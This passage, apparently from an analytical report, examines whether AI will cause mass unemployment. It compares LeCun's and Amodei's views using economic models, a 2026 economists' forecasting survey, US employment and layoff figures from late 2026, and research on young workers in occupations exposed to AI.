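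Nobody knows how the complexity of real tasks is distributed, so we can't use the model to predict which future to expect. The model also assumes that everyone who wants to work can, so displacement lowers pay and can't produce Amodei's 20% unemployment. In practice, many people would refuse work at a quarter of their old wage or be unable to move to the remaining jobs.

Korinek and Suh add that societies may reserve "nostalgic jobs," such as priest or judge, for people. If there are enough of these jobs, wages could keep rising even after full automation becomes technically possible. ESPAI respondents are told to ignore such jobs, so HLMI could arrive while people still hold many of them.

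### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

Restrepo reaches the more hopeful-sounding conclusion that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before. But their pay can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a company could rent enough computing power to do an accountant's job for $30,000 a year, it wouldn't pay an accountant more than that. This limit doesn't fall to zero, because computing power always has other valuable uses.

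The economy then grows with the supply of computing power while wages stay below their ceiling, so workers receive a shrinking share of income. Once the economy has 100 times as much computing power as it would need to replace every worker, labor's share is at most about 1%. Nearly all income goes to the owners of the computers, and how well ordinary people live depends on whether they own some of the computers or receive part of that income through taxes.

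Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, supports the claim about total wages with a thought experiment. A small group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce things the old way, earning their old wages. If they would earn less outside the zone, the economy would gain from their move, and in a competitive economy that gain wouldn't go unused. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that AGI's owners would pay more for, though Restrepo thinks AGI would also help expand the supply of these resources.

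The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no computing power at all. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's simple case above, wages end at exactly the level they had before any automation, far below their peak. In both models, people who already benefit from computers could end up earning less than they do now.

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a blog post, offers another reason for hope: by the law of comparative advantage, people could possibly, though not certainly, keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because computing power used for one job isn't available for another. Restrepo agrees that people may keep working, especially in areas such as hospitality and live performance that the economy doesn't need in order to grow, but argues that if people did half of the essential work and AI did the rest,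 the human half would hold back growth. The economy would eventually use AI for both halves, and the cost of computing power would then limit pay in both.

Restrepo also shows why AGI could be easier on workers if it arrives early, while computing power is scarce, than if it arrives later, when computing power is plentiful. When computing power is scarce, employers automate gradually as more becomes available, and total wages rise throughout. If it is already plentiful, employers automate each kind of work as soon as an AI can do it, and wages for the people who did that work can drop suddenly.

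### Where LeCun's five economists stand

Acemoglu comes closest to LeCun on how large AI's effects will be over the next ten years, but a modest gain in productivity can still come with serious losses for particular workers. Restrepo, a frequent coauthor of Acemoglu's, uses similar task-based reasoning to conclude that AI would permanently change what labor is worth. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that AI isn't qualitatively different from earlier technologies.

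Autor's research supports LeCun's argument from history. Korinek and Suh cite it for the observation that innovation usually creates new tasks for people, and Autor co-wrote the research behind the 60% figure for new professions. The argument also fits Aghion's work with Benjamin and Charles Jones, which inspired Korinek and Suh's first scenario, in which machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks every year and wages keep rising. Both economists' work supports LeCun's argument as long as some tasks remain that only people can do.

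Brynjolfsson and McAfee agree with LeCun only in part. In their 2014 book *The Second Machine Age*, they expected digital technology to make society richer but warned that it would leave behind many people with ordinary skills. Anthropic's framework cites Brynjolfsson's more recent research as evidence that entry-level workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI have seen weaker employment growth. This is the group Amodei warned about, though weaker growth is much less severe than losing half the jobs.

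## What surveys forecast for employment and what the records show

A survey of economists and other forecasters found far more disagreement about AI's effects than about how fast it will advance. This suggests that LeCun and Amodei's dispute about jobs is not mainly about when AI will advance. Employment records show that young people in the occupations most exposed to AI have fallen behind, but total employment shows little effect so far.

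### Forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Experts could earn $100 an hour, but only about 3% of those invited finished it. Only two of the economists came from a group of especially well-known economists, such as Nobel Prize winners, so the results may not reflect the views of the five economists LeCun recommended.

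Respondents considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, much like those in LEAP's first survey:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant that can do half of day-long freelance software jobs.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory.

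An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are, but it doesn't have to be in use. The rapid scenario is therefore close to HLMI, though it covers most tasks rather than all. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public 18%.

These are the median economist's forecasts for the United States. The last column is the forecast that doesn't assume any scenario.

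| | Recent figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly economic growth, 2030 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2050 | | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labor-force participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Labor-force participation, 2050 | | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2030 | 71.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
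| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

Labor-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall even with slow AI progress, mainly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues treat the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios as AI's effect. In 2050 this gap is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

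Even the figures in the rapid scenario are within the range of American history. Its 3.5% growth is below the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in the late 1930s.

The economists' unemployment forecasts look very far from Amodei's 10% to 20%. With rapid progress, they expect 6% in both 2030 and 2050, compared with 5% if progress is slow. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Combining the two forecasts for 2050 gives the share of adults with jobs:

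slow progress: 59.2% × (1 − 5%) ≈ 56.2%

rapid progress: 55.0% × (1 − 6%) = 51.7%

If everyone who left the labor force because of rapid progress were still looking for work, unemployment would be about 9% in 2030 and about 13% in 2050. The 2050 figure is within Amodei's range. These estimates are rough, and some of those people would have chosen to retire early in a richer economy. Still, the economists and Amodei disagree less about how rapid progress would affect employment than the official unemployment rate suggests.

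Slow adoption was the economists' most common reason for expecting modest economic effects. They estimated that generative AI would assist with 10% of work hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI could outperform people at most of their work, the economists expected it to assist with only 24% of work hours.

The economists' forecasts for particular occupations were unrelated to a standard measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI. A majority expected most blue-collar occupations to shrink by 2030, but the economists were more evenly divided about white-collar ones.

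### Whether forecasters disagree about speed or effects

Karger and colleagues also measured where the economists' disagreement comes from. They used variance, a measure of how widely possible outcomes are spread, and divided it into four parts. The paper illustrates the method with two invented people forecasting economic growth:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth with rapid progress | Growth otherwise |
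| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Both are also unsure how much growth each scenario would bring. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Pool the two forecasts. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Pooled growth is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it, because each scenario gives more weight to the forecaster who thinks it likelier.
2. Measure disagreement about speed. Give A and B the same pooled growth figures but let them keep their own probabilities. A then expects growth of 4.38% and B expects 2.78%, which gives a variance of 0.65.
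3. Measure disagreement about effects. Within each scenario, compare A's growth forecast with B's. Averaged over the scenarios, the variance is 0.19.
4. Add each person's own uncertainty, which contributes 4.74 for which scenario will happen and 0.47 for growth within a scenario.

The total is 6.05, so disagreement about speed accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for 3%. If the real economists had answered like this, their timelines would have divided them more than their economics did. Their actual answers showed the opposite:

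| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects at a given speed | 78.7% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects at a given speed | 16.1% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about speed | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about speed | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The median economist's forecast of labor force participation in 2050 is 4.2 percentage points lower under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. But even when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 50% to 60%. Knowing exactly how fast AI will advance would therefore not resolve most of their disagreement.

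One weakness is that the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which is likelier counts as disagreement about effects. This can't matter much, because the median forecasts for the two are only 2.2 points apart in 2050. A more serious problem is that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists could imagine the same AI in 2030 but very different AI in 2050, and that difference would also count as disagreement about effects. The 2030 figures largely avoid this problem, and in those the economists still disagreed far more about effects than about speed.

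The sample also included few people as confident of fast progress as Amodei, but adding more of them probably wouldn't reverse the result. If half of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and half certain that it wouldn't happen, the two groups' average forecasts for participation in 2050 would have differed by about 4 points. That difference would have produced a variance of about 4, compared with about 18 from disagreement about effects.

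LEAP asked its panel a shorter version of the same questions in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as the median economist in the main survey did. Yet LEAP's economists forecast slightly higher participation in 2030, at 61.4%. LEAP's computer scientists thought rapid progress a little less likely than its economists did, but they expected lower participation if it happened, with a median forecast of 50% in 2050 compared with the economists' 55%.

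An older survey did find a link between timelines and views about jobs. In early 2017, Toby Walsh asked 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics experts and several hundred readers of a news site which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. They also dated HLMI, using Müller and Bostrom's looser definition. These are the results from *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*:

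| Group | 50% year for HLMI | Average number of occupations at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robotics experts | 2065 | 29.0 |
| AI researchers | 2061 | 31.1 |
| News readers | 2039 | 36.5 |

People who gave later dates for HLMI also tended to judge fewer occupations at risk, but the link was fairly weak. AI researchers expected HLMI 22 years later than the readers did, but listed only 15% fewer occupations as at risk. Both groups of experts thought that over 40% of the occupations were at risk by 2037, decades before they expected HLMI.

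Walsh's result is compatible with the newer survey because the questions differ. Whether an occupation is "at risk of automation" depends mostly on what machines will be able to do, so people who expect more capable machines should list more occupations. Karger and colleagues asked how many people would be working, which also depends on employers, new jobs and government policy.

### Employment and layoffs in late 2026

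US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, partly because 178,000 people left the labor force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers have added an average of 70,000 jobs a month so far in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025 but well below the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024.

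Weak job growth doesn't necessarily mean AI is displacing people. Because of retirements and lower immigration, the US economy now needs to add at most 40,000 jobs a month to keep up with its working-age population, down from over 150,000 in 2024. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* also reports that new claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in more than 57 years and there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person.

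The labor force participation rate isn't a clear sign of AI's effects either. It was 61.8% in November, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. In less than two years it has fallen half as far as the economists in Karger's survey expected it to fall by 2030, but economists point to retirements and immigration policy as likely causes.

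Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, and roughly 0.1% of the labor force in total. The count excludes jobs lost when companies stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI.

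A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas shows that these attributions are unreliable from month to month. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The swings probably depend more on when large employers announce cuts and how they explain them than on changes in how useful AI is.

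Goldman Sachs has also estimated AI's effect on jobs without relying on company reports. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the bank's economists found AI was replacing about 25,000 jobs a month and adding 9,000 by making workers more productive. The net loss of 16,000 a month raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage point over a year, according to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt*. By June the bank's estimate of the net loss was 11,000 a month.

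Those estimates omit some of the people building data centers. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centers has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, so the gain doesn't make up for the losses of the people affected.

Employers in other countries report little job loss too. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of companies using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those not using it. Growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI, which could hide some losses. But if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, we would expect a visible difference.

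McCrory, the Anthropic economist, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers whose jobs include few.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest evidence of harm concerns people just starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the other group. The study found no such gap among more experienced workers and no widespread job displacement.

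A 19% gap for one group can easily go unnoticed in national figures. About 164 million people work in the United States. Suppose young people in the most exposed occupations would normally hold 2% of those jobs. A 19% shortfall would then be about 600,000 jobs, or 0.4% of the total, and many of the people who missed out on them would have found other work.

Such moves also make the gap larger than the job loss. If a graduate takes a job in a restaurant instead of at a software company, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group, and both changes widen the gap.

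This study and McCrory's can both be right. The Stanford researchers link the gap mainly to reduced hiring, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation, so unemployment figures by occupation can miss the people employers have stopped hiring.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, argues that employers are simply neither hiring nor firing much, according to Fortune (2026). A hiring freeze protects people who already have jobs and hurts those looking for their first one. But a freeze alone doesn't explain why young people in exposed occupations have done worse than other young people. The gap also widened in the first half of 2026, when overall job growth was recovering.

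Another possibility is that exposed industries hired too many people during the boom of 2021 and 2022, then cut back as borrowing became more expensive. This explanation would fit software companies well, but it becomes less convincing each year the gap grows, because the effects of a hiring boom should eventually wear off.

Danish data pose a bigger problem for the idea that AI is responsible. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but the declines were not strongly linked to whether the workers' employers had adopted AI. If AI were doing the work of junior staff, we would expect the biggest declines at companies that used it. AI could still reduce junior hiring at companies that don't use it, if they expect to adopt it soon or lose business to competitors that already have.

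AI could also reduce hiring without doing anyone's work, if companies pay for it by cutting their staff budgets. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoffs, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing those jobs. If so, hiring could recover when AI spending slows, even if AI keeps improving.

On the evidence so far, AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but nobody has reliably measured its share.

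### Fast progress on freelance work

The Remote Labor Index shows how little employment figures can reveal about AI's progress. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

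Over roughly the same period, US unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. Part of the explanation is that the best model is only a few weeks old and freelance projects are a small part of the economy. Another part is that an AI can improve enormously before it is worth using.

Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project. Running an AI and checking its work costs $120, and if the result isn't good enough, the client hires the freelancer anyway. The average cost of trying the AI first is

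$120 + (1 − success rate) × $500

| Success rate | Average cost of trying AI first |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5% | $608 |
| 21% | $515 |
| 41.3% | $414 |

Hiring the freelancer straight away is still cheaper after the AI's success rate rises from 2.5% to 21%. At 41.3%, trying the AI first saves about $86 a project, and freelancers lose about two projects in five. The costs are invented, and the real threshold will vary by type of work. But where such thresholds exist, a year of stable employment doesn't show that the next year will be stable.

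### What would support LeCun or Amodei

About 10 million more people would have to be out of work for unemployment to reach the bottom of Amodei's range by May 2030. The number of unemployed people would have to rise by roughly 240,000 a month for three and a half years, about 15 times Goldman Sachs's higher estimate of AI's current effect. The national figures show no sign that such a rise has begun.

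Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs looks less remote. An earlier version of the Stanford study, from 2025, found a gap of 13% for young workers in the most exposed occupations, so the gap grew by about six points in a year. At that rate, it would exceed 40% by the spring of 2030. This projection is crude because it relies on two figures, and a gap between two groups isn't the same as a share of jobs eliminated. Still, Amodei could be roughly right about entry-level jobs even if his unemployment forecast is badly wrong.

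If Amodei's broader view is right, the gap should spread to workers in their thirties and forties, and unemployment should rise faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Law, finance, consulting and software should also weaken at about the same time.

LeCun expects the economy to adapt as it has before. His view would be more plausible if the gap stopped growing while companies continued to adopt AI. That might happen because employers redesign junior jobs around the new tools, or because they find they still need to train juniors to become managers. He would also be right if many exposed jobs disappeared but the people who lost them found new work about as quickly as after earlier waves of automation.

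Goldman Sachs found that people laid off since 2025 from jobs highly exposed to AI searched for work about a month longer than other laid-off workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to still be unemployed after a year. UA.News reports that these effects are similar in size to those of earlier technologies, which is what LeCun would expect. However, the bank had to infer from people's occupations and industries whether AI had displaced them, because the survey it used had no question about this.

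The effect of AI on unemployment depends on how fast workers are displaced as well as how many. *'AI Labor Disruption'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers, or around 15 million people, over ten years. That is an average of 125,000 people a month. If each needed six months to find another job, about 750,000 would be unemployed at any time, adding 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If employers displaced the same 15 million people within two years, the rate would rise by about 2.2 points, and by more if so many people searching at once made jobs harder to find.

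Acemoglu expects AI to cause net losses of less than 2% to 4% of jobs over the next five years. Even 4% would be well below what Amodei's unemployment forecast requires, but it would still mean about 6.5 million fewer jobs.

A recession would make the figures harder to interpret. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If unemployment reached 10% in a recession in 2028, Amodei's number would be right, but AI might not be the main cause. The recovery would be more informative. It would support LeCun if employers rehired junior analysts and programmers as business improved, and Amodei if those jobs didn't return and the people who had held them couldn't find comparable work.
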